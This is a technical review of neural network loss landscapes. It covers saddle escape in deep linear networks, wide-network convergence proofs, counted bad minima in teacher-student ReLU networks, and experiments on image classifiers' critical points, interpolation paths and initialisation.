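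The times for two and three weights follow a general pattern. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, found that with initial weights of scale α, leaving the origin takes a time of order ln(1/α) for two layers and α^−(L−2) for L > 2 layers. With five layers and α = 0.01, the time is on the order of a million. They proved that the path then approaches a second saddle, where each matrix has rank 1. This happens with probability 1 for up to three layers and with probability at least one half for more. They conjectured that the path continues from saddle to saddle, with the rank increasing by one each time.

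Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derived the same laws for nonlinear networks with smooth activation functions, provided that the target has some linear correlation with the inputs. The delay depends on the number of layers that start with small weights, not on the total depth, so a deep network with only two such layers has a logarithmic delay.

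Gradient descent can be very slow even from a standard initialisation. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, extended the two-weight example to a product of k weights, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The average size of one weight is about 0.8, so the average size of a product of 50 is about 0.00001. The slope along each weight is proportional to the product of all the others, so it is also tiny, and gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in k even though the landscape has no bad minima. Shamir also trained products of two to eight 25 × 25 matrices, allowing up to a billion steps per run, and the results suggested that the number of steps can grow exponentially with depth there too.

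*Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2019) proves that in a wide enough linear network, gradient descent from a random start reaches a global minimum without the exponential dependence on depth. Achour and colleagues reinterpreted a proof of this kind in terms of the landscape. They showed that degenerate saddles still exist, but gradient descent doesn't encounter them if the network is wide enough and the initialisation is standard.

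### Very wide nonlinear networks

Width can also make nonlinear networks tractable. In a very wide network, many tiny changes to the weights add up to a large change in the output, so no single weight has to move far. Over such short distances the output is nearly a linear function of the parameters, and the squared loss is nearly a bowl. This is the neural tangent kernel regime, sometimes known as lazy training. If u is the list of the network's predictions on the training examples and y the list of right answers, then

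du/dt = H(y − u).

Each entry of the kernel matrix H is the inner product of the network output's gradients on two training examples. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above some positive constant, the error shrinks exponentially.

Du, Póczos and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that this happens in networks with one hidden ReLU layer, if no two inputs are parallel. While the weights stay close to their starting values, few units switch on or off, so H barely changes. The error then falls exponentially, which keeps the weights close to their starting values. This argument works only if the layer is wide enough. For N training examples and a failure probability of δ, the required width is of order N⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H in the limit of infinite width.

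The first proofs for deep networks required even greater width. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) reports that earlier work on deep ReLU networks required every hidden layer to be at least order N⁸ wide, and reduces the requirement to a single wide layer. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (2020) needs only N units in one layer, followed by narrower ones, but its method doesn't work for ReLU.

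The mean-field limit is another way of taking the width to infinity. It treats each hidden unit's weights as a point in a cloud and tracks how the cloud moves during training. Because the network's output is an average over the cloud, the squared loss is convex as a function of the cloud's distribution, even though it isn't convex in the weights. Gradient descent can still fail to reach a global minimum, because it can only move units and can't remove one and create another elsewhere. Du and colleagues' 2018 paper describes a proof by Chizat and Bach that overcomes this problem for an infinitely wide layer.

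The table compares the widths, leaving out constants and the factor 1/(λ₀⁴δ³), which would raise the first row further.

| Proof | Network | Width needed for N examples | For N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (2018) | One hidden ReLU layer | N⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| Deep ReLU proofs before Nguyen | Every hidden layer wide | N⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| Nguyen | Deep ReLU, one wide layer | N to N³, depending on initialisation | 10³ to 10⁹ |
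| *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* | Deep, smooth activation, one wide layer | N | 10³ |
| Mean-field limit | One hidden layer | Infinite | Infinite |

The layers of real networks are usually hundreds to tens of thousands of units wide, and training sets range from tens of thousands of images to trillions of words. Most real networks are therefore narrower than even N units. They can still have more parameters than training examples. Du and colleagues mention Wide ResNet, an image classifier with 100 times as many parameters as examples. At that ratio, a network trained on 1,000 examples would have 100,000 parameters in total, but their theorem requires roughly 10¹⁸ units.

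"No bad valleys" theorems, which guarantee that every point has a path down along which the loss never rises, also rely on great width. Furman and colleagues note that for many types of network the known proofs work only under extreme overparameterisation. Width helps because, if the last hidden layer has at least N units and maps the N examples to linearly independent vectors, some choice of output weights fits every example exactly. The loss is convex in the output weights, so moving them in a straight line towards that choice never raises it. Such a proof must also cover the points where the vectors are not independent.

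This path exists whatever the labels are, so it could lead to a perfect fit of random labels. It also leaves the hidden layers unchanged, so a network that followed it would fit its training data without having learned any useful features, and we could infer nothing about the population loss from the low empirical loss.

The kernel regime has the same weakness. Jacot and colleagues proved that, with the larger initial weights of this regime, a linear network starts closer to a global minimum and further from every saddle as its width grows. This makes training easy. They then trained networks on 20% of the entries of a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1 and tested them on the rest. In the kernel regime, the networks predicted the missing entries no better than guessing zero for all of them. Much smaller initial weights put the start near a saddle and led to long plateaus, but the error on the missing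 entries approached zero.

The mean-field limit allows hidden units to learn features, and plateaus still occur in it, but a theorem about infinite width doesn't establish how wide a real network has to be. Linear networks keep the saddles and plateaus of deep learning but can represent only linear functions. Furman and colleagues add that real networks can represent and quickly evaluate some functions that gradient descent cannot learn in polynomial time, and that neither linear networks nor kernel models reproduce this. Linear networks contain no such functions, and a kernel model takes about as much computation to evaluate as to learn. Their tree tensor networks, which generalise linear networks, do contain such functions.

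## Small ReLU networks learning from a teacher: landscapes whose bad local minima can be counted

The theorems about linear and very wide networks do not cover nonlinear networks of modest width. When such a network is small and its task is artificial, theorists can find its bad minima and measure how often training ends in them.

A ReLU unit with weight vector w turns an input x into max(0, w·x). In the usual set-up, a fixed "teacher" network adds up k such units with weight vectors v₁, …, v_k, and a "student" network adds up n units of its own. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimise

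L = ½ E[(Σ max(0, wᵢ·x) − Σ max(0, vⱼ·x))²],

where the entries of x are independent standard Gaussian numbers. This is a population loss, so a shortage of data can't be the reason for any trap in it. A student with n ≥ k can reach zero loss by copying the teacher. In this section "overparameterised" means n > k, so the comparison is with the target function and not with the amount of data.

The order of the copies doesn't matter, so when n = k there are k! global minima, which is 720 for six units and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20. *No spurious local minima in a two hidden unit Relu network* (Luo, Wu and Lee, 2018) proved that with two hidden units every local minimum is global, but this turned out not to hold for larger networks.

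### How to prove that a trap exists

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied teachers whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. They ran gradient descent until it stalled at a loss clearly above zero. Gradient descent on a computer almost never lands exactly on a critical point, so they had to prove that one was nearby.

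Let ε be the size of the slope where descent stopped, λ the smallest Hessian eigenvalue there, and B a bound on the third derivatives. Moving a distance t in any direction then changes the loss by at least

−εt + ½λt² − (1/6)Bt³.

If ε is tiny and λ is positive, the middle term outweighs the other two for some small t. The loss is then higher everywhere on a small sphere around the stopping point than at the stopping point itself, so the lowest point inside the sphere is a local minimum. It isn't global, because the loss cannot fall to zero over so short a distance. Safran and Shamir checked the inequalities with exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors. For six units, the sphere had a radius of about 10⁻⁷ and the loss was about 0.025.

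They proved in this way that bad minima exist when the teacher and student have the same number of units, for every number from 6 to 20. With five or fewer units, gradient descent always seemed to reach a global minimum. The result also holds for most randomly drawn teachers if the input has enough dimensions, because random vectors are then nearly at right angles to each other.

Safran and Shamir also ran descent from 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a verified bad minimum.

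| Teacher units | Student of the same size | Student with one extra unit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | None |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two or more extra units they found no bad minima at all, among students of up to 20 units.

Students stuck in these minima still fit the teacher fairly well, even though their loss is bad compared with zero. A model that always predicted the average output of a 20-unit teacher would have a loss of about 3.4, and the stuck students of that size averaged 0.033, about 1% as much.

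### Units that point the wrong way

The bad minimum that Safran and Shamir published for six units shows why a student gets stuck. Five of the student's units each nearly copy a different teacher unit. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher unit, with a component of −0.60 along its vector. The other five each have a component of 0.308 along that vector, so the six components add up to 5 × 0.308 − 0.60 = 0.94. By this measure the student nearly matches the teacher, whose total is 1.

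If the sixth unit reversed direction while the others stayed fixed, the total would be about 2.1 and the loss would rise from 0.025 to about 0.31. To reach a global minimum, the sixth unit has to reverse while the other five straighten up, and any small step towards this raises the loss.

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, showed that the same mechanism produces whole families of bad minima. They described the student by its overlaps instead of its weights. With d inputs, the overlaps are

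Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ/d and Rᵢₘ = wᵢ·vₘ/d,

where they scaled the weights so that a vector of ordinary length has an overlap of 1 with itself. Q records how the student's units relate to one another, and R records how they relate to the teacher's.

For Gaussian inputs and a given teacher, the loss depends only on these overlaps. A student with 17 units and 784 inputs has 13,328 weights, but with a 17-unit teacher it has only 442 distinct overlaps. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the overlaps follow a closed set of equations that does not involve the number of inputs. At a minimum of the loss, all the overlaps must stop changing.

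Solving 442 equations at once would still reveal little. In the runs that got stuck, Huang and colleagues noticed that some of the student's units were anti-aligned, meaning they pointed against a teacher unit, as in the example above. They therefore assumed that the anti-aligned units all share one set of overlaps and the remaining units all share another. When student and teacher are the same size, this reduces the system to 11 equations, which they solved numerically for each possible number of anti-aligned units.

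Each solution has its own loss, so the theory predicts a discrete set of loss levels. The final losses of 10,000 runs clustered at those levels. The number of levels is limited because the aligned units have more to compensate for with each additional anti-aligned unit, and eventually the arrangement becomes unstable.

The levels also appeared in simulations with realistic numbers of inputs, though they were more blurred with 196 inputs than with 784. Stochastic gradient descent with small enough steps follows the same path as ordinary gradient descent, so it ends in the same places. The activation function matters more. Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, also produced anti-aligned units, but a few runs with an S-shaped activation function produced none.

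### Adding one or two units

Safran and Shamir's runs suggested that even one extra unit helps a great deal. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) proposed an explanation. When a student is at a bad minimum, splitting one of its units, w, into two units αw and (1 − α)w, with α between 0 and 1, leaves the output unchanged and the slope at zero, but adds directions in which to move.

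The two parts can tilt in opposite directions. With α = ½, the tilts cancel wherever both parts are on, so the output changes only near the boundary where the original unit switched on. The output always rises there, because one part now switches on a little early. If the student's output was too low around that boundary, on a suitable average, then tilting the parts reduces the loss, so the bad minimum has become a saddle.

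Safran and colleagues proved that at least one unit can be split in this way if the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to no more than k. They couldn't prove that every bad minimum meets this condition, but in hundreds of runs for each size from 6 to 100 units, every one they found did. In those minima, splitting any unit would have produced a saddle.

Extra units make the global minima easier to reach, but they complicate the landscape nearby. When n = k, the loss is bowl-shaped close to each global minimum. Safran and colleagues proved that with even one extra unit, there are points of negative curvature arbitrarily close to every global minimum at which no unit is zero.

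Splitting also doesn't show whether the wider network has new bad minima. Arjevani and Field, in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022), identified several infinite families of symmetric bad minima and proved that adding two units removes all of them. Adding one unit is enough for one of the families.

Huang and colleagues found that other traps survive. They ran students of 17, 18 and 19 units against a teacher of 17, with 10,000 random starts for each size:

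| Anti-aligned units at the end | 17 units | 18 units | 19 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero loss) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

With 18 units they also found minima with five and six anti-aligned units, and some runs at that size had not settled.

One extra unit removes all minima with a single anti-aligned unit, as the splitting argument would suggest. Minima with two or more can persist. Huang and colleagues found that these are new arrangements in which the extra unit takes part, rather than just the old minima with an idle unit added, so an analysis that starts from the smaller network's minima would miss them. With two extra units, bad minima are rare enough that experiments can miss them. For a teacher of 17 units and a student of 19, Safran and Shamir found none in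 1,000 runs, while Huang and colleagues found a few dozen in 10,000.

The figure for 19 units is less certain than it looks. When Huang and colleagues compared training methods, they reported that 77.5% of runs reached zero loss with plain gradient descent, and 99.5% when they also trained the output weights. Both figures are well above their result for 18 units. Extra units also help only if the student can shrink them. When Huang and colleagues fixed the length of every weight vector, a student with 19 units could not shrink the two it didn't need, and its loss never fell below about 0.355.

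It isn't clear how many extra units a larger teacher would need. In Safran and Shamir's runs with one extra unit, the share that failed rose from 0.1% to 49% as the teacher grew from 10 units to 19. A fixed number of extra units may therefore not be enough.

### A trap that survives at every width

For some teachers, adding units to the student never removes every bad minimum. In *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) constructed a teacher with two inputs and three units, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. They proved that students of this teacher have a bad minimum at every width from three units up. At the three-unit student's bad minimum, one unit can be split into any number of parallel copies without creating a path that lowers the loss, so wider students have a bad minimum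 too.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the proofs of convergence at infinite width. In the wide versions of the trap, all the student's units lie along three directions, whereas a very wide network with random weights starts with units pointing in every direction.

The same paper proves that adding a linear skip connection to the student removes this trap. The connection adds a term b·x to the student's output, where b is learned in training. Suppose the teacher's weight vectors all lie in one plane, its output weights are positive, and the student has a skip connection and at least as many units as the teacher. Then every local minimum at which the student's output weights are nonnegative has zero loss.

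The proof starts from the identity max(0, z) = ½|z| + ½z. The skip connection can supply the linear part, ½z, so the units only have to fit ½|z|, which is the same for z and −z. An anti-aligned unit computes max(0, −z) instead of max(0, z), and the skip connection can correct this by adding z, since max(0, −z) + z = max(0, z).

The theorem doesn't cover the teachers that Safran and Shamir studied, because six vectors at right angles to one another can't all lie in a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the restriction to a plane is unnecessary. Their method applies only to networks with one hidden layer, so the effect of skip connections on deep networks remains an open question.

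### Channels that look like minima

In all the traps so far, the student's weights settle at finite values. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) found places where training appears to have settled but the weights are still moving very slowly. Their networks had trainable output weights and mostly smooth activation functions such as softplus, a rounded version of ReLU.

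Suppose two units have nearly equal input weights, w + εΔ and w − εΔ, and large opposite output weights, 1/(2ε) and −1/(2ε). Together they compute

[σ((w + εΔ)·x) − σ((w − εΔ)·x)] / (2ε),

where σ is the activation function. As ε shrinks, this approaches (Δ·x)σ′(w·x), a linear function of x that the slope of σ switches on and off. If this function would help to fit the data, training keeps reducing ε. But the pair never computes it exactly, because that would take infinite output weights. At ε = 0.01 the output weights are ±50, at ε = 0.001 they are ±500, and the improvement in loss gets smaller each time.

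The result is an endless channel in the landscape that slopes down very slightly. Martinelli and colleagues found that gradient descent from standard random starts entered such channels with substantial probability, and more often when the target function was rough. The losses there were similar to those at ordinary minima. The channel's walls steepen as training goes on, which limits the size of a stable step, so in practice training makes hardly any progress along the floor.

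The channels run alongside the lines of critical points that come from splitting a unit, and parts of those lines can be traps. In small networks without bias terms (constants added to each unit's input), 10% to 30% of runs ended on such a line, with two units having the same input weights. Adding biases removed almost all of these traps.

### From the whole distribution to a finite sample

Real training uses a finite dataset, which makes it easier to prove that bad local minima exist. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* proves that, for almost all practical datasets, the empirical loss of a ReLU-like network with one hidden layer has infinitely many local minima. The proof doesn't establish how often training ends up in them.

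Bad local minima can exist and still be very unlikely starting points for training. If every unit in a ReLU network is off for every training example, small changes to the weights have no effect on the output. All such settings are local minima, and there are infinitely many of them. But for a network with 10 units and no biases, and 100 training inputs at right angles to one another, the chance that random initial weights turn every unit off in this way is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. Training could still end in such a state after starting elsewhere, so only runs like Safran and Shamir's can measure how often training gets trapped.

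Zimmermann and colleagues proved that, given enough data, the empirical landscape of their networks with skip connections shares some of the good properties of the population landscape. For any fixed radius, if the sample represents the distribution well enough, every empirical minimum that is the lowest point within that radius has zero loss, again provided that the student's output weights are not negative. There could still be bad minima that are the lowest points only within a smaller radius.

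Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026) proved in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* that such dents do persist in a related problem. They studied phase retrieval, as Maillard and colleagues did, but their loss takes the absolute value of the difference between (xᵢ·θ)² and (xᵢ·θ*)² instead of squaring it. The loss for each measurement then has a kink wherever θ matches that measurement exactly.

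The population loss is benign in the strict sense, and its only minima are the solutions θ* and −θ*. But in any fixed dimension of four or more, the empirical loss has a bad minimum with probability above 0.136, however large the sample. The average number of bad minima grows with the sample size n, at least as fast as n^(d/2−1) in d dimensions.

Wang and colleagues explain the mechanism with a one-variable example, −t² + c|t|, where c is the average of n standard Gaussian numbers. The average of this function over all samples is −t², which has a hilltop at zero. But c is positive in half of all samples, and then c|t| is larger than t² close to zero, so the hilltop has a dent in it. More data make the dent smaller but no less likely. With n = 10,000, a typical positive c is about 0.01, which gives a dent that extends 0.005 on either side of zero and is 0.000025 deep.

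Wang and colleagues' theorem covers only phase retrieval, but ReLU networks have kinks too, so a proof that their population loss is benign doesn't by itself show that their loss on a finite sample is. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the bad minima matter in practice. In four dimensions, with 12 to 64 measurements, more than half of their random problems had at least one. In 100 dimensions, they ran a version of gradient descent with a little added noise, starting near the population loss's saddles, where they had proved the bad minima lie. Success became much more common at around four measurements per unknown, and with enough measurements the method usually found the solution.

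## Image classifiers: what experiments on trained networks found

Unlike in a teacher–student problem, the lowest possible loss on real photographs usually isn't known in advance. But a large network can often fit its training images almost perfectly, and a loss close to zero leaves little room for improvement. Most experiments on image classifiers therefore try to explain why training works. Many used the small datasets MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. All losses below are empirical.

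### The search for critical points

The theory of random functions predicts that critical points with high loss have many downhill directions. In 2014, Dauphin and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to compute the whole Hessian, using images shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels. Since gradient descent moves away from saddles, they searched with Newton's method, which fits a quadratic function to the loss around the current point and jumps to where that function has zero slope. The method can lead to a minimum, a saddle or a maximum. For MNIST they ran 200 searches, half from points near the path of a training run and half from random weights.

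The points they found lay along a curve on which loss rose with index, and none of the minima had high loss. The result became famous as evidence that real networks resemble random functions in this respect.

Six years later, Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, showed that such searches often stop at points that aren't critical. A simplified version of their example is the function ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x. Its slope is x³ − 6x + 9, which is zero only at x = −3. But the slope also has a local minimum of about 3.3 near x = 1.41. A search that starts at x = 3 and works by reducing the slope will move toward 1.41 and can get stuck there, because a small step either way makes the slope larger. Gradient descent would continue past that point because the slope there is not zero.

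With many parameters, the same thing happens wherever the gradient is nonzero but the Hessian multiplied by the gradient is zero. A small move along the gradient then leaves the gradient almost unchanged, so the search has no indication of which way to go. Frye and colleagues call these points gradient-flat. The search for critical points therefore has its own bad local minima, which are minima of the gradient's size rather than of the loss.

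They first tested their version of Newton's method on a linear network, whose critical points are known from Baldi and Hornik's formulas, and it recovered them. They then tried a nonlinear network with two small hidden layers, on MNIST images shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels. Of 100 searches, 14 ended at a likely critical point, 28 ended in a gradient-flat region, and 58 ended at neither. Yet when they plotted loss against index at the flattest point of each search, they got much the same rising curve as Dauphin and colleagues. The few likely critical points didn't follow that curve. They all had a low but nonzero index and the same loss as a network whose parameters are all zero.

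Dauphin and colleagues didn't report how small the slope had to be for them to count a point as critical, so readers can't tell from the paper how many of their points really were critical. *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions* (Frye, 2020) concludes that the famous results "need an asterisk". The curve is therefore weak evidence that bad minima are rare, though this doesn't show that they are common.

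Frye and colleagues found one bad minimum, in a network with 1,160 parameters and 50 randomly labelled images. Its loss was ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as for a network that gives two labels even odds. A network with all its weights at zero does that, so the minimum may be the origin. The network had three layers of weights, so near the origin its loss is flat to second order, as in the three-weight example. Training also added a penalty on the squares of the weights, which forms a bowl centred on the origin and turns the degenerate saddle there into a minimum. With ordinary training, the same network avoided this minimum and classified at least 48 of the 50 images correctly.

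Another experiment by Dauphin and colleagues holds up better. They trained a network with seven hidden layers to reproduce MNIST images, and stochastic gradient descent stalled at an error of 1.0. They then switched to a method that divides the step in each direction by the size of the curvature in that direction, so it takes longer steps where the landscape is flat. The error fell to 0.57, so gradient descent hadn't been stuck in a bad local minimum, though it may or may not have been near a true saddle.

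### The straight line from start to solution

In *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* (2014), Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe trained seven models, including image classifiers and a language model. For each one, they measured the loss along a straight line through parameter space from the initial weights to the final ones. In most of the models, the loss fell all the way along the line. A convolutional network had a low barrier near the start, and one generative model had a local minimum with high loss on the line, which training had gone around.

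Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that these tasks were "relatively easy to optimize". But the test is limited because the line's endpoint is unknown until training is over, and training doesn't follow the line. They also pointed out that they had only looked at networks that performed well, perhaps because people had searched extensively for settings that made them easy to train.

Later work found many exceptions. Lucas, Bae and colleagues repeated the test with newer training methods in *Analyzing Monotonic Linear Interpolation in Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (2021). The table shows the percentage of runs in which the loss rose somewhere along the line, for classifiers of digits and clothing that reached a training loss below 0.1. Each percentage is based on between 4 and 24 runs. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, and batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network to a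 standard range.

| Step size | SGD | SGD with batch normalisation | Adam | Adam with batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0% | No run succeeded | 100% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 83% | No run succeeded | 100% |

The networks with a barrier on the line were not noticeably harder to train. A barrier there therefore doesn't indicate that training will be difficult, and its absence can't explain why training succeeds.

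Lucas and colleagues also offered a partial explanation for why the loss often falls steadily. As the weights move along the line, the network's outputs trace a curve that ends at the right answers. If the curve turns by less than a right angle in total, the squared error must keep falling, because moving away from the right answers and then coming back requires a turn of at least a right angle. Networks whose weights had moved further in training tended to have curves that bent more sharply, and large steps, Adam and batch normalisation all made the weights move further.

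The steady fall also occurs in networks other than image classifiers. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) reports it in all 60 trials with networks trained to solve physical equations.

### What a two-dimensional plot can hide

A line covers very little of a landscape with a million dimensions. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) plotted two-dimensional slices instead. They chose two random directions and measured the loss on a grid of points around a trained network's weights. Rescaling the weights can make the same function look flat or sharp, so they scaled each random direction to match the sizes of the network's weights.

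The best-known pictures in "Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets" compare ResNets with and without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the next few layers and add it to their output. With 20 layers, the skip connections made little visible difference. With 56 layers, the slice through the loss landscape was a smooth bowl for the ResNet with skip connections and full of ridges and pits for the one without. The contrast was even stronger at 110 layers. Making the layers wider also smoothed the landscape.

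All the plots showed a bowl around the solution with rougher ground further out, and Li and colleagues suggested that this is why the starting point matters. A typical network with standard initial weights starts with a loss below 2.5. In the networks that train well, the bowl extends up to a loss of 4 or more, so training probably starts inside it and may never reach the rough part. In deep networks without skip connections, the bowl is shallower and training probably starts outside it. Li and colleagues couldn't train a 156-layer network without skip connections. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because a plot around one solution doesn't include the starting point.

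If a slice curves downwards somewhere, so does the full landscape, but the smooth pictures can mislead, because a slice can look like a bowl when the full landscape doesn't. *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2023) explains why. A random direction mixes all the principal directions, so its curvature is on average proportional to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and the positive eigenvalues can hide a minority of negative ones.

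They gave the example of a saddle with 800 directions of curvature 1 and 200 of curvature −1. If the random directions used for plotting have standard Gaussian entries, the curvature along one of them averages 600, with a standard deviation of about 45, so a negative value is practically impossible. None of their 10,000 random plots showed a saddle. Even with 1,000 directions of positive curvature and 800 of negative curvature, only about 0.5% of the plots showed one.

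They then examined a ResNet-56 that Li and colleagues had trained. The solution looked like a minimum in a random slice. Its largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 5,008, but its smallest was −16.4, and a plot along the two corresponding eigenvectors showed a saddle. The difference between a minimum and a saddle hardly matters in this case, because the network classified every training image correctly and its loss was 0.00092. This loss can't be negative, so following the downhill direction could reduce it by at most that amount.

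Li and colleagues also mapped the most negative curvature around their solutions, to check whether their random slices were hiding it. In the regions that looked like bowls, the negative curvature was tiny compared with the largest positive curvature, while in the rough regions it was strong. The contrast between the networks is therefore real, even though a bowl in a random slice doesn't establish that a solution is a minimum.

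### Does training behave like a cooling glass?

Physicists can learn about a landscape from how a system moves through it, without finding any critical points. A glass that cools quickly gets stuck far above its lowest energy, much as descent in the spherical spin glass stalls at the threshold. It also shows ageing, which means it changes more slowly the longer it has been cold.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, looked for the same signs in four networks, including an 18-layer ResNet. They saved the weights at one moment during training, measured how far the weights had moved after a further time t, and repeated this from later moments. While the loss was falling, the networks aged, meaning that the later the starting moment, the longer the weights took to move a given distance. But the loss kept falling almost to zero, which the spin glass can't do in any reasonable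 time. After that the ageing stopped, and the weights drifted near the bottom of the landscape.

Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that training slows down because more and more directions become flat, not because it has to cross barriers. Theory suggests that networks with a single hidden layer have no barriers if the layer is wide enough, yet training also slowed down in their network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units.

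When Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut that hidden layer to 10 units, the loss on CIFAR-10 instead levelled off well above zero, and the weights stayed for a while in a limited region before moving on, as in a glass. They conjectured that there are two phases, an easy one for networks with more than enough parameters for the data and a hard one for networks with too few. The small network's high loss doesn't show that training got stuck, because 10 units may be unable to fit the images much better. They left open whether a much longer search would find good minima.

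Kerr Winter and Janssen later found less resemblance to glass (*Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, 2024). They trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a controlled amount of noise, which plays the role of temperature. They saw ageing at low temperatures, but the weights never got trapped in a small region, and the relaxation time stayed finite at every temperature above zero.

### Paths between solutions

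Two training runs from different random starts end at different weights. Goodfellow and colleagues found that the straight line between two such solutions can cross a barrier of higher loss. Lucas and colleagues also found barriers between ten clothing classifiers, but none on the straight lines from every starting point to every solution. A landscape of separate valleys is one of three possible explanations for a barrier between solutions.

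Suppose a network computes max(0, ax) + max(0, bx), and the target is |x|. The network matches the target exactly when a = 1 and b = −1, or when a = −1 and b = 1. Halfway between these two settings, both weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. With standard Gaussian inputs and a loss of half the mean squared error, the loss is 0 at both settings and 0.5 at the midpoint.

One explanation for the barrier is that the two solutions are the same network with its units listed in a different order. If so, reordering the units in one would give the other, and the barrier would disappear.

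The straight line also isn't the best route. With only two units, every route has a barrier of at least 0.25, because a has to pass through zero, leaving one unit to fit what takes two. Adding a third unit with weight c removes the barrier. The loss is zero whenever the positive weights add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1, so the weights (a, b, c) can go from (1, −1, 0) to (0, −1, 1), then to (−1, 0, 1), and finally to (−1, 1, 0), in three straight segments with zero loss, even though the loss on the direct line still rises to 0.5.

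Lucas and colleagues cite two 2018 papers, one by Draxler and colleagues and one by Garipov and colleagues, that connected separately trained networks by paths made of straight segments. The loss stayed low along these paths, a property known as mode connectivity. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) tested whether differences in the order of units contribute to the barrier, which is the rise in loss along a straight line between two trained networks. It matched the units of the two networks as closely as possible before drawing the line. For very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, this removed almost all of the barrier, but narrower networks still had one.

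These results suggest that the solutions training reaches belong to one large connected region, or to reordered copies of it. They don't rule out bad minima in parts of the landscape that training never reaches, because every path in these experiments began and ended where training had already succeeded.

### Starting in the wrong place

To find poor local minima, researchers have to choose unusual data or start training from unusual weights. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, 2016) constructs small datasets whose loss surfaces have very poor local minima. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2019) uses an ordinary dataset, CIFAR-10, and changes the initial weights.

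A ReLU network provably has local minima with the same loss as those of a simple linear classifier. If the biases are large enough, every unit is on for every training image, so the network computes a linear function on those images. A small enough change to the weights leaves every unit on, and the function stays linear. If it was already the best linear function, the change can't lower the loss. The network is then stuck at the linear classifier's loss, although it could reach a much lower loss with some of its units off.

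They then trained fully connected networks from several kinds of starting point:

| Initial weights | Loss before training | Loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.60 | 0.006 |
| A copy of a trained linear classifier | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| 20 added to the biases | 31.2 | 2.33 |
| Biases random between −50 and 50 | 51.4 | 2.32 |
| Biases random between −10 and 10, no momentum | 12.2 | 0.22 |

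A network that gave all ten categories equal probability would have a loss of ln 10, or about 2.30, so two of these networks learned nothing useful. In the last row, the milder biases led to a poor result only when Goldblum and colleagues also turned off momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

The bad minima were also much sharper than the good ones. At the minimum that copied the linear classifier, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 114,000, compared with 24 after standard training. By the 2/λ rule, plain gradient descent can settle there only if its step size is below about 0.00002.

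The landscapes of ordinary image classifiers contain bad minima, and training can end in them. Goldblum and colleagues concluded that training normally avoids them because people have refined initialisations and optimisers over many years. The usual success of training is therefore weaker evidence about the landscape as a whole, since engineers discarded the settings that failed and the remaining successes show only the parts of the landscape that their chosen methods can handle.

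A bad starting point can make a network less accurate on new images even when its training loss reaches zero. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) first trained networks on images with random labels until they had memorised the labels, then continued with the correct ones. The networks fitted the correct labels perfectly, and as quickly as networks with an ordinary start, but did far worse on new images. The table gives the test accuracy of 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10, all of which classified at least 99.99% of their training images correctly.

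| Training method | Ordinary start | Start from random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
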